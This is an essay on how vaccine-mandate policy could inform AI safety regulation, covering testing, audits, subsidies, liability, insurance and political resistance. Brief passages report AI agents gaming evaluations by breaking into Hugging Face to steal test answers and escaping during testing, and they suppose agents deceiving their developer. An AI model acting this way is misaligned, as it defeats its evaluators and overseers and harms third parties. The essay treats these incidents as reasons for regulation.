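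A developer that can choose its own tester has a reason to pick a weak one. When testers look for a dangerous ability, the developer wants them to find nothing, and an incompetent tester will miss the ability even if the model has it. A regulator could instead assign testers and pay them from a fee charged to every developer.

Companies could also learn to pass the tests without making their models safer. They might train a model to refuse the exact questions on the test while leaving similar ones unprotected. A model can even cheat without its developer's help, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping questions secret and changing them often, but this makes results harder to compare over time. A measles vaccine protects a child even if the parents only want a school place, whereas a developer that only wants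 to pass may get a certificate without making its model much safer.

### A security audit

Security is closer to vaccination in this respect, because protecting the model weights well is itself the precaution. An auditor can check who has permission to copy the weights, whether the company records each access, and whether hired hackers can get in.

A serious audit would probably cost more than a standard test, since each company's systems are different and the auditor needs access to the most sensitive ones. It would also have to be repeated, because a company could tighten its controls for the week of the visit and relax them afterward. A company could also limit the audit to the servers its customers use and leave out its research computers. Unannounced visits would make both tactics harder.

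Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028. An auditor paid by the developer could lose the next year's contract by writing a harsh report. Rotating auditors every few years would weaken this incentive to be lenient.

### A log of computing use

A log of computing use would be the cheapest record to collect, because cloud companies already measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long in order to bill for them. Training a model above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes too much computing to overlook. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a training run at the threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

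When a developer rents its computers, the log of their use comes from another company, although some cloud companies have invested in their customers. Developers that own their data centers would be reporting on themselves. An inspector could compare their logs with their electricity use, which would expose a large hidden training run but perhaps not a small one.

A developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none saw the whole, or label the training as ordinary customer use. The regulator would need to combine logs from all of a developer's suppliers and ask what the largest jobs were for.

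The log would be most useful for confirming a delay. If a law required every developer to pause large training runs for six weeks, officials could check the log to see whether the chips had stopped or moved to other work. The log wouldn't show how a model behaves or how secure its weights are, and a company could comply with a computing limit but still find ways to train a more dangerous model with fewer operations. Regulators could use the log to find out which models exist, including those a company keeps for its own staff, and then send testers to examine them.

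## Lowering the cost of compliance and paying for harm

Penalties work best when people can comply easily, so governments seldom rely on penalties alone. Countries that mandate vaccines usually supply them free, offer catch-up schedules for children who have missed doses, and run clinics for families who have trouble reaching a doctor. Many also compensate the few people injured by vaccines. Similar support could help AI developers comply with safety rules, but some safety measures cost far more than a vaccine, and many developers are rich.

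### Free vaccines, catch-up schedules and clinics

Making a vaccine free isn't always enough to get people vaccinated. According to *Financial incentives and COVID-19 vaccinations*, by Červený, Hellebrandt and Kravec, Slovakia offered COVID-19 vaccines free to every resident, but by December 2021 only 49% of the population had received one, compared with an EU average of 66%. Many Slovaks distrusted the vaccine. Others had little contact with the health system, including many Roma people, who often live in poor, segregated rural communities. Mobile clinics make vaccines easier to reach in such places, which free vaccines and fines don't do.

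A catch-up schedule lets families who are behind on vaccinations comply as soon as they start it. New York allowed this when it abolished nonmedical exemptions. Without this option, parents whose children were years behind would have had no quick way to keep them in school.

AI regulators could offer developers something similar, with a fixed date for each overdue measure. But a child halfway through a vaccine series poses little danger to classmates, while an untested model on sale could do serious harm before its developer completes the tests. The schedule should therefore require tests for the worst dangers first and allow more time for documentation.

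Governments could also pay for the tests. Assessing eight companies every quarter would take about 19 full-time people, a trivial expense for a government. Free tests would help small developers most, since they are the least able to hire qualified testers.

### How the US vaccine injury program works

A mandate makes parents accept a very small risk partly for other people's benefit, so it seems unfair to leave them with the bills if the vaccine injures their child. Compensation may also make vaccination more acceptable. In the vaccination game, compensation lowers r, the perceived risk of the vaccine relative to the disease, though money can't fully make up for a serious injury.

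The United States had a more urgent reason to create its National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, describes how public alarm about vaccine safety, partly caused by sensational television programs, led to a surge of lawsuits in the late 1970s and 1980s. Some manufacturers stopped making vaccines, and the rest raised their prices. Congress wanted to protect the supply of childhood vaccines and make it easier for injured people to get compensation.

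A tax on each vaccine dose funds the federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries. The tax is $0.75 for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25, according to *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* from HRSA, the federal agency that administers it.

An injured person files a petition with a federal court, where an official called a special master decides the case. The main tool is a table of 14 injuries, which lists the vaccines that can cause each one and how soon the first symptom must appear. If a petitioner's injury matches the table, the special master usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the petitioner must show that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause. Petitioners don't have to prove that the manufacturer or doctor was careless, so the program is called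 "no-fault". It usually pays petitioners' legal fees even when they lose.

Successful petitioners can receive medical expenses, lost income and a set death benefit (Hickey and Rogers 2025, *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries*). Petitioners who are dissatisfied with the result, or whose claims take too long, can still sue, but the law limits what they can argue. The statute protects a manufacturer from claims over unavoidable side effects if it prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper directions and warnings (Gossett and Wong, *Supreme Court Rules That Federal Vaccine Law Preempts All Design-Defect Claims*). In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the statute blocks every claim that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine (Congressional Research Service, *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption*).

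Compensable injuries are very rare. From 2006 to 2024, the program found 1.89 petitions eligible for compensation per million doses distributed. Its payments have averaged about $394,000 since it began, so compensation costs roughly 74 cents per dose, almost exactly the tax on a vaccine against one disease. The trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025.

The program has become slow because the law allows only eight special masters and the number of petitions has grown. Petitioners can leave after 240 days without a decision, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number do.

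The separate federal program for COVID-19 vaccines is much less generous. It has no injury table for them, requires stronger proof and doesn't pay legal fees. KFF reports that by March 2026 the program had found only 95 of 6,827 decided claims eligible. Most people who use it can't go on to sue.

Copying either program for AI would be difficult. Protecting vaccine manufacturers from lawsuits helps the public get vaccinated, because the manufacturers supply the precaution itself. An AI developer supplies the product that may cause the harm, so protecting it could weaken its reason to be careful. Vaccine injuries are separate events that researchers can count, so legislators can set a tax that covers them. No one knows the expected harm from each use of a frontier model, and a single disaster could cost more than a fund had collected in decades.

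### What Slovakia bought with its payments

On November 26, 2021, Slovakia announced payments of €200 or €300 for people aged 60 and over who got vaccinated. About 847,000 people qualified and were paid automatically, at a cost of €245 million. The larger payment was nearly 60% of the average monthly pension.

Červený and colleagues compared people just old enough for the payment with people just too young. The two groups should otherwise have been very similar, so a jump in vaccination at the cutoff is good evidence that the payment caused it. The study found no such jump at age 62, where the payment did not change.

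Červený and colleagues estimated benefits at older ages in two ways, once assuming that the effect stays constant after 60 and once assuming that it falls steadily to zero by 80. They consider the second assumption more realistic because older people have more reason to vaccinate without being paid.

| Dose | Payment | Uptake just below the cutoff | Effect of payment (percentage points) | Benefit per €1, constant effect | Benefit per €1, falling effect |
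|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €200 | 7.2% | +3.2 | €2.22 | €0.40 |
| Second | €200 | 75% | +4.7 | €0.10 | €0.06 |
| Third | €300 | 65% | +17.1 | €0.24 | €0.11 |
| All | | | | €0.30 | €0.12 |

The percentages cover only people who were due for each dose. The payment was much better at bringing vaccinated people back for a booster than at persuading people who had previously refused. Greece's monthly €100 fine seems to have got about 40% of its older holdouts vaccinated, far more than Slovakia's 3.2%. The studies used different methods and periods, so the real gap may be smaller, but the results don't support the idea that rewards work better than penalties.

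The scheme was expensive because between 87% and 93% of the payments went to people who would have had the dose anyway. Each additional dose therefore cost about €2,200 to €3,900. The payments may also have only brought some of the extra boosters forward by a few months.

The benefit figures count only hospital costs and years of life saved. They leave out any reduction in transmission, which Červený and colleagues expected to be small by early 2022. The analysis also counts the payments entirely as a cost, although the pensioners still had the money. The scheme would look less wasteful in a broader accounting of society's gains and losses.

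A smaller payment might have worked nearly as well. In a Swedish trial, paying people about $24 raised first-dose uptake by 4 percentage points. But a trial in California found no effect from $10 or $50, so a small payment won't necessarily work everywhere.

Slovakia could have cut the cost significantly by paying only people who got vaccinated after the announcement. But that would have rewarded people who had waited over those who had vaccinated promptly, and in a future pandemic people might delay vaccination until they were offered money. Any government that pays AI developers to adopt safety measures will likewise have to decide whether to pay those that have already adopted them.

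### Tax credits and preferences for safety work

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes rewarding AI safety instead of compelling it, partly because American politicians currently have little interest in new mandates. Under a tax credit for safety research, a developer would document what it spent and subtract part of that from its tax bill. Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and the act's tax credits led them to spend some of it on researching rare diseases.

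AI developers may need a similar push. Arbel recounts that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured at the time, but later gave the team only 1% to 2%.

A credit reduces free-riding by making other people pay for part of a precaution that benefits them. If a safety measure costs a company C and brings it a benefit of b, the company will adopt it voluntarily once the credit exceeds C − b. For a $10 million research project worth $8 million to the company, a credit of a little over $2 million is enough.

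The main objection is that safety research is hard to tell from other research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks track a model's general abilities. Arbel suggests audits, and argues that developers already invest so heavily in capabilities that they would have little reason to do more of that work disguised as safety research. But a company could collect the credit by relabeling capabilities work already under way.

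Even honest claims could cost the government a lot. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on safety research, and a 20% tax credit leads it to spend $550 million. The government would pay $110 million for $50 million of extra research. Applying the credit only to the increase would cost $10 million, but a company that had always invested heavily would get less than one that had neglected safety until then. The credit would also do little for a company that owes no tax, unless the government paid it out in cash.

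Arbel would also give tax credits to customers who buy from certified developers. Developers would pay for certification but gain a price advantage. The credits could also influence foreign companies, just as American incentives for energy-efficient appliances led manufacturers abroad to redesign their products. Arbel mentions 10% as a possible rate. At that rate, if every Anthropic customer had qualified in the third quarter of 2026, when the company's revenue was $17 billion, the credits would have cost $1.7 billion.

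Preferences in government purchasing are cheaper. Arbel suggests developers with strong safety records could also get faster security clearances and access to government datasets for safety research. These benefits matter most to companies that want government work, and other developers can ignore them.

### Liability protection for certified developers

Governments can also offer developers protection from lawsuits, at no direct cost to the budget. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards couldn't be sued under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, when someone misused its model to hurt others.

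The protection wouldn't apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it wouldn't affect other laws, such as those on consumer protection. It also wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over agents that escaped during testing.

Ball argues that suing a developer for its customers' crimes is like suing a phone company for fraud committed by telephone. Lawsuits are also an inefficient way to help victims. Ball cites estimates that about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the vaccine injury program.

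The plan would reduce free-riding by giving careful companies liability protection that their careless rivals don't get. But the protection is worth only as much as the liability it removes. If a developer faces a 1% chance of losing $50 billion in such lawsuits, protection is worth about $500 million. The developer would accept an audit that costs a few million dollars, but not a standard that required a delay costing $1 billion. A developer that expected few successful lawsuits might not join at all.

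The most serious objection to Ball's plan is that it could leave victims uncompensated. The vaccine program took away some rights to sue but created a fund to pay people instead. Ball's plan would remove the claim against the developer without creating a fund, so victims would have to seek compensation from whoever misused the model, who may be penniless or impossible to find. Ball suggests that legislators could limit developers' protection to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. That would preserve lawsuits over the largest disasters, but most victims of smaller harms would still be uncompensated.

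Developers might also choose the most lenient auditor. To prevent this, Ball would let the government revoke an auditor's license, which would end protection for all its clients at once and so give them a reason to avoid lax auditors. But if most of the industry used the same auditor, officials might hesitate to punish so many companies for one failure.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require developers to buy insurance against the harm they might cause. A developer would pay a premium and let the insurer inspect its work, and the insurer would pay victims up to the policy's limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this makes accidents less likely. Insurers can charge careless customers more, make them pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. But insurance creates moral hazard, which means people take less care when someone else will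 pay for the damage. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect.

The earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster shows both possibilities. In it, a company with only $50 billion to lose gains $1 billion by skipping a safety measure, and skipping it adds a 1% chance of the disaster. If the law required $150 billion of insurance, an insurer that noticed the omission would raise the premium by 1% of that, or $1.5 billion, which is more than the company would gain. If the insurer didn't notice, the premium would stay the same, and the company would also lose less in any disaster costing under $150 billion.

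Insurance can therefore reduce free-riding by charging a company for danger before anyone is hurt, provided the insurer can estimate that danger. Making this estimate is the main difficulty, because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Competing insurers may also set premiums too low to win customers, or settle for superficial safety checks. Trout would therefore require insurance only for catastrophic risks and encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally one the developers own together. The law would forbid a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund this research.

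A single insurer could shut a developer out of the market by refusing cover. If the developers owned the insurer together, they could use that power against a new competitor, so a regulator would need to hear appeals.

### Making developers answer for each other

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other developers should pay the rest. American states already charge the remaining insurers in a similar way when an insurance company fails.

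Each developer would promise to cover part of its rivals' unpaid damages. It would get little directly in return, since the others would normally pay only after it had run out of money. Companies would therefore be unlikely to join voluntarily, and Friedman would make participation compulsory.

The plan addresses free-riding more directly than the others, because one company's carelessness would cost its competitors money. Suppose there are eight developers, and one causes $125 billion of damage, about as much as Hurricane Katrina, but can pay only $50 billion. The other seven would owe the remaining $75 billion, an average of $10.7 billion each. If one developer's work adds a 1% chance of such a disaster, its rivals face a combined expected loss of $750 million. They would have good reason to inspect its work or share a safety tool they had developed.

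Each company might still leave the inspecting to the others, since the one that did it would bear the whole cost but avoid only its own share of the loss. Competitors also have good reasons to keep their research secret. Antitrust law may limit their cooperation too, and Friedman suggests an explicit exemption.

The main objection is moral hazard, since a company might take more risks if its rivals will pay for part of the damage. Friedman prefers to address this by making the responsible company pay everything it can first, so that it would have at least as much to lose as it does now.

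Friedman also wants riskier companies to owe a larger share, but suggests estimating risk from computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure a company's size. A large developer would owe just as much after improving its security, so the formula would need to include the results of outside audits.

Shared liability also can't cover the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than the whole AI industry could pay. And the plan depends on courts finding developers liable, so it would conflict with Ball's plan when a disaster began with a customer's misuse.

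### Why governments can't simply pay for a delay

Červený and colleagues put the cost of a COVID-19 vaccine at €30 a dose, and a government can easily cover that for everyone. Paying AI developers to delay a release for safety could cost far more. If a six-week wait costs a developer $1 billion and brings it $100 million in benefits, a government would have to pay it more than $900 million to make waiting worthwhile. Paying eight such companies for one delay would cost more than $7.2 billion.

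That could still be worthwhile if the delay prevented enough harm. But officials would have to rely largely on the companies' own estimates of their losses, which every company would have reason to exaggerate. The largest payments would go to the companies with the most revenue. A developer that had planned to wait anyway might announce a faster schedule to be paid for abandoning it, much as people might put off vaccination in the hope of a reward.

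Requiring every developer to wait costs the government much less. It also reduces each company's loss, because no rival can win its customers with a newer model in the meantime. The companies and their customers would still lose something from the delay, but taxpayers wouldn't have to compensate some of the world's richest companies for not endangering people.

Public money is better suited to tests, security reviews and similar costs that are small for a government but heavy for a small developer.

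### Sharing safety methods

Developers can also make safety cheaper by sharing what they learn. Arbel gives the example of Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let its competitors use the design. Other carmakers didn't have to invent their own, and no government had to pay them.

A method for detecting deception in a model could spread in the same way. Once one company has developed it, others can use it without taking it away from the first. Sharing can also help an unwilling company comply, because a few engineers may be able to install a precaution that once needed a research team.

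But companies have less incentive to develop a method that rivals can easily copy for free, because it gives them little advantage. Arbel suggests letting inventors charge a modest royalty while requiring them to license the method to everyone on fair terms. A government could also pay for the research once and publish it, which would cost far less than subsidizing every developer separately.

Some methods may be unsafe to publish. Research on controlling a model can reveal how to make it more capable, and an attacker who knows how a safeguard works may find a way around it. Developers could share these methods privately through a trusted outside body. Ball notes that an intermediary would also reduce the antitrust risk when competitors exchange information.

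Sharing can't reduce the burden of waiting, because a company loses time during a delay. It also doesn't guarantee that other companies will use what they are given. Volvo introduced its seat belt design nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars.

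## Resistance, repeal and ways around a mandate

Even a mandate that is easy to obey can fail after it becomes law. Compulsion may turn people against the precaution, opponents may get the law repealed, and those it covers may move somewhere it doesn't apply. Researchers disagree most about whether compulsion backfires.

### Experiments on compulsion

Reactance is the anger people feel when someone restricts their freedom, along with the urge to win it back. *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination* (Betsch and Böhm, 2016) tested its effect on vaccination in an online game with 297 players. The first vaccine was compulsory for 144 players and voluntary for the other 153, and the second was voluntary for everyone. Compulsion angered players who already had a negative view of vaccines, and uptake of the second vaccine fell by 39%.

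This is a warning about mandates that compel some vaccines and leave others voluntary. But the evidence from actual mandates of this kind is more encouraging, because coverage for vaccines that American schools did not require often rose too.

Surveys in Germany also found resistance to compulsion. For *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, Schmelz and Bowles (2021) asked 2,653 people in spring 2020 and again that autumn whether they would agree to a COVID-19 vaccination. The share who fully agreed to vaccination enforced by the government fell from 44% to 28%, although daily infections had risen fifteenfold. Support for voluntary vaccination stayed at about two-thirds.

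Schmelz and Bowles suggest that some people dislike being controlled. Others would vaccinate to help their neighbors, but feel less moral responsibility once the government decides for them. A mandate may also make people suspect that officials distrust them or expect them to dislike the vaccine. And it makes seeing others get vaccinated less persuasive, because someone who had to get vaccinated hasn't shown any confidence in the vaccine.

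A third survey, in May 2021, suggests that timing matters. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, followed 2,018 people through all three surveys. Only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination every time, compared with 16.5% for enforced vaccination. Three-quarters of those who always opposed enforcement had been willing to vaccinate voluntarily in at least one survey, so an early mandate might have turned passing doubts into lasting opposition. A mandate that summer would have done less harm, because most willing people would already have had a dose. The survey suggests that it would have won over almost as many of the still undecided as it put off.

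These surveys deliberately asked how people felt about being vaccinated, not whether they would obey a mandate. In *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate*, Albarracin, Jung and colleagues (2021) asked Americans what they would do. In the largest of their four studies, 606 people imagined that their employer either required vaccination against a new disease or left it up to them. On a five-point scale of how likely they were to vaccinate, people who imagined a requirement averaged 3.59 and those who imagined a choice averaged 3.36. People especially prone to reactance responded to the requirement in much the same way as everyone else.

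The difference is small, and intending to get vaccinated isn't the same as getting vaccinated. The two sets of results are also compatible, because people can resent a rule and still comply. Resentment may do more damage to precautions that remain voluntary. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021), a study of 4,629 people in Germany and the United States, found that anger at a COVID-19 mandate can reduce the intention to get a flu vaccine.

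### American states with and without COVID-19 mandates

Rains and Richards looked for the same effect in American vaccination records in a 2024 PNAS study. They compared 19 states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination for groups such as state employees with 22 states that banned such mandates. According to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*, first vaccinations did not change significantly between the two months before a mandate and the two months after, though the study could have missed a small effect. States with mandates had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states with bans. Rains and Richards concluded that mandates had put people off voluntary vaccines.

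Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, replied that this conclusion depended on a statistical error. Rains and Richards had adjusted for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate, which a mandate may change. Suppose a mandate raises a hesitant state's rate to that of a more willing state without one. The adjustment treats the two states as alike, but the hesitant state will probably still have a lower flu vaccination rate, and the mandate will wrongly appear to have caused the difference.

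Fitzgerald reran the analysis without the adjustment. A negative number in the table means lower uptake in states with mandates:

| Vaccine | With the adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 booster | −0.072 | +0.045 |
| Adult flu | −0.119 | +0.058 |
| Child flu | −0.179 | +0.079 |

All three results change sign. But states that chose mandates differed from states that banned them in many other ways, as Fitzgerald points out, so the study can't show whether mandates increased uptake.

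*How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (Brosi, Tung and colleagues, 2026) studied state bans on vaccine mandates by comparing counties within 150 miles of the borders of states that had them. The bans had no clear effect overall. Where a governor imposed one by executive order, weekly first doses among people under 65 rose by about 40% relative to comparison counties, but bans passed by legislatures made no difference. Brosi and colleagues think the orders reassured people who had felt threatened by mandates, but it isn't obvious why a legislature's ban wouldn't do the same. Some bans also came in spring 2021, when states were opening vaccination to younger adults on different dates, which may account for part of the rise.

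Mandates enforced by job loss produced clearer gains. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* associates state mandates with increases of 2.90 to 5.97 percentage points in the share of health workers vaccinated, from starting levels of 84% to 88%. The gains came within four weeks of the announcements. Natalia and colleagues cite a study of nursing home staff in which coverage rose by 5.4 points in states that required vaccination and by 2.2 points in states that accepted regular testing instead. Measles coverage among children rose by 4.0 points in the four states that abolished nonmedical exemptions. Reactance may have reduced these gains, but it did not cancel them.

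A mandate can also have political effects that vaccination rates don't measure. Attwell and Hannah report that California's childhood mandates hardened the views of both people who accept vaccines and people who refuse them, which shaped later fights over the law.

### Whether companies would react like patients

The strongest personal objection to compulsory vaccination, that it violates bodily integrity, doesn't apply to a company. Executives may resent a rule, but competitors and investors limit how far they can act on that resentment.

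A mandate could also reduce AI developers' voluntary precautions, for financial reasons. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety and a new law requires $40 million of tests it wasn't running. Managers might pay for the tests by cutting safety research the law doesn't require. Voluntary precautions would then fall, as voluntary vaccination did in Betsch and Böhm's game, but because of budget limits rather than anger.

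A mandate would also hide how seriously developers take a danger. When a developer delays a model voluntarily, its rivals can infer that it is worried enough to lose money, which they can't infer from a compulsory delay. This is a reason to wait before legislating only if voluntary delays are persuading other companies to slow down, and no industry-wide slowdown has followed Anthropic's delay.

### Florida and other rollbacks

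In September 2025, Florida officials announced a plan to end all school vaccine requirements, which no state has done. KFF's *A Look at Recent Changes to State Vaccine Requirements for School Children* (2025) noted that the plan would have to go through the state legislature. More than a year later, every requirement was still in force.

In August 2026 Florida's health department tried by itself to drop four vaccine requirements for school entry, those for hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis, as Sheridan (2026) reports in *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*. The measles requirement would have stayed. The proposal also extended the religious exemption to moral and ethical beliefs and let parents keep their children's records out of the state vaccine database, according to CBS News' *Florida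 continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools*.

The department had dropped the wider exemption by October 1 (Sexton, 2026, *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration's proposed vax rule*). Later that month, opponents filed a legal challenge alleging that the administration had ignored rulemaking procedures and exceeded its authority (Sexton, 2026, *Proposed school, daycare vaccine changes challenged in administrative court*). The challenge, whose backers include the Florida Academy of Family Physicians, stalled the rule. A hearing is set for December 14-18 (WUSF, 2026, *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18*).

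Other states have weakened their mandates without ending them. KFF counted ten states that changed their vaccine rules for schools or childcare in 2025, and in nine of them the changes could increase nonmedical exemptions. The governor of West Virginia, which had allowed only medical exemptions and had some of the country's highest vaccination rates, ordered officials to accept religious and personal objections, and lawsuits followed. Idaho, where 15.4% of kindergartners already had an exemption, gave its legislature control over which vaccines schools require. Only Colorado made a change likely to protect coverage, by letting officials consider recommendations from independent medical groups as well as federal advisers.

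Public support for school vaccine mandates remains high despite these changes. In KFF's polling, 81% of parents said public schools should require measles and polio vaccines, with some exceptions. But few parents follow disputes over exemption forms or vaccine databases, so a determined minority can have more influence over these rules than over the mandate itself.

Attwell and Hannah note that governments rarely end childhood mandates altogether. COVID-19 mandates ended much sooner, which they attribute, in early findings, to falling infections, ideology, public mood and party politics. AI safety laws could also be short-lived if voters see them as a response to one alarming incident.

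An AI law is safer from a hostile administration if its main duties are in a statute, since an agency can't remove those on its own. But legislators are slow to update technical details.

### Why governments tighten mandates

Politics can also make mandates stricter. Attwell and Hannah used 36 interviews, official documents and news coverage to explain why Italy, France, Australia and California tightened their mandates between 2015 and 2017. They distinguish functional pressure, when the vaccination system is failing, from political pressure, when campaigners or journalists demand action.

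Italian court rulings falsely linked vaccines to autism, and the country's coverage with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from 90% in 2010 to 85% in 2015. The region of Emilia-Romagna began excluding unvaccinated children from early education in 2016, and other regions wanted to do the same. A measles outbreak with 5,408 cases in 2017 then helped persuade the national government to act.

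In France, a lawsuit by opponents led to a stricter law. Parents complained that they could get the mandatory vaccines only in combination with voluntary ones. The country's highest administrative court gave the government six months to provide separate vaccines or change the law. Manufacturers wouldn't or couldn't supply them in time, so the government made the voluntary vaccines mandatory too.

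Australia had high vaccination coverage and no outbreak that threatened its system. But Claire Harvey, deputy editor of a Sydney newspaper, wrote or commissioned more than 35 articles and editorials about vaccine refusal and proposed restrictions. The paper also publicized anti-vaccine campaigners' abuse of bereaved parents.

California's measles outbreak began at Disneyland in December 2014. It infected 131 residents and killed no one. Smaller outbreaks had not moved legislators, but this time parents organized. One collected 20,000 signatures, and state senator Richard Pan's staff put parents in touch with one another. Pan waited to act until the parents were ready and there was evidence that the disease was spreading among unvaccinated Californians.

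All four governments tightened their rules, so the study can't show how often similar pressure achieves nothing. But Australia's experience shows that a campaign can succeed without an outbreak, and California's shows that a small outbreak can be enough if people are ready to use it.

The Hugging Face intrusion may have had a similar effect on AI policy. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, in September 2024. In November 2026, four months after the intrusion, he proposed a plan that goes well beyond SB 53. One incident and one governor are not enough to prove that the intrusion led to the plan. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a successor would have to carry it through.

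Campaigners for AI safety also have a harder task than California's parents did. A parent could worry about an unvaccinated child in their own child's classroom. Few voters have such a direct stake in how a company isolates its test agents, but the company does.

### Lobbying and OpenAI's change of position

Much of the resistance from AI developers came before any law was in force. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Its successor, SB 53, was also weakened after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The changes included dropping independent audits and cutting most of the maximum fine.

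Vaccine refusers had much less success in California, where legislators abolished nonmedical exemptions despite unprecedented opposition. AI developers have more to bargain with than vaccine refusers do, including jobs, tax revenue and technical knowledge that legislators lack. They can also sue under American law, which protects companies' speech and property. A developer could argue, for example, that a requirement to publish a safety plan is compelled speech.

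OpenAI's position changed after its models caused an incident. On August 21, 2026, it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web. It proposed that developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and that the law require better cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

The request supports the idea that a company will accept a burden if its competitors must bear it too. After the intrusion, OpenAI had to improve its monitoring anyway, and an amendment would impose similar costs on its rivals. OpenAI may also have wanted to repair its reputation or influence a tougher law that it expected to pass.

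OpenAI's proposal defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover an agent that escaped onto the internet without breaking into anything, or one that deceived only its own developer. Legislators could accept OpenAI's support for covering models before release and still write a broader definition.

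### Federal override

Congress could override the California, New York and Illinois AI laws with a single act. American vaccine mandates largely lack this weakness because states decide what schools require, so repeal in Florida would leave other states' mandates intact.

Congress has already considered overriding state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a lawsuit might block one. A more recent draft House bill would override state laws on AI development for three years.

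Developers have a reasonable argument for a single national rule, since fifty different laws would multiply paperwork without necessarily making models safer. For now, the three state laws are similar enough that the extra paperwork is modest. A federal law could also be stronger than the state laws, for instance by requiring tests before release. The danger is an override that removes the state duties without replacing them, since even a three-year gap would be long for frontier AI.

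### Homeschooling after California's repeal

Some people get around a mandate by leaving the setting where it applies. After California abolished nonmedical exemptions in 2016, parents could still avoid the vaccine requirements by homeschooling. *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* (Patel, McFadden and colleagues, 2022) examined whether more parents did so.

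Patel and colleagues counted children from kindergarten to eighth grade in three kinds of homeschooling: public independent study programs, homes registered as private schools, and private schools that support teaching at home. The data covered four school years before the law and four after. Using an interrupted time series, they compared the level and trend of homeschooling in the two periods and found no significant increase associated with the law.

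Homeschooling grew over the period from 0.8% of students to 1.9%. By the study's lower count, the number of homeschooled children rose from about 35,000 in 2012–13 to 44,000 in 2015–16 and 87,000 in 2019–20. Growth averaged about 3,000 children a year before the law and more than 10,000 a year afterward.

Homeschooling was also rising nationally, so the faster growth might have had nothing to do with vaccines. But the study had no comparison states, and its eight years of data gave it little statistical power. Its 95% confidence interval for the law's effect on all homeschooling ran from a fall of 2.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.2, which is more than the state's entire homeschooling rate. So although the study found no proof of an exodus from schools, there could have been one.

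Any shift to homeschooling was probably small compared with the gain in vaccination. Homeschooling among kindergartners rose by 1.5 percentage points over the whole period, including the years before the law, while Nyathi and colleagues estimated that measles coverage rose by 3.3 points. Some of that gain could still come from unvaccinated children leaving school.

Patel and colleagues suggest that many parents had easier options than homeschooling, such as a medical exemption or a school that didn't enforce the rule. Homeschooling could become more attractive as those options disappear. California tightened medical exemptions in 2019, too late for the study to show much of the effect.

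### Crossing a border

People can avoid a mandate more easily when it covers a small area. Nine American cities required proof of COVID-19 vaccination at indoor venues, and Pharmacy Times' *US Vaccine Mandates During COVID-19 Did Not Raise Vaccination Rates* describes a study that found no consistent increase in first doses. *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* points out that people can visit a neighboring city far more easily than a neighboring country. This difference could help explain why national certificates worked better in France and Italy.

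But many willing residents of these cities had already had a dose, so uptake had less room to rise. Fitzgerald also cites a study of New York City that found an increase, although the city combined its venue rule with cash payments and mandates for employees.

An AI developer can't avoid California's law just by moving its headquarters to Texas, because it would still be offering its models to Californians. Giving up those customers would cost far more than complying. It could move some research or computing abroad, but the law would still apply to the company and its models.

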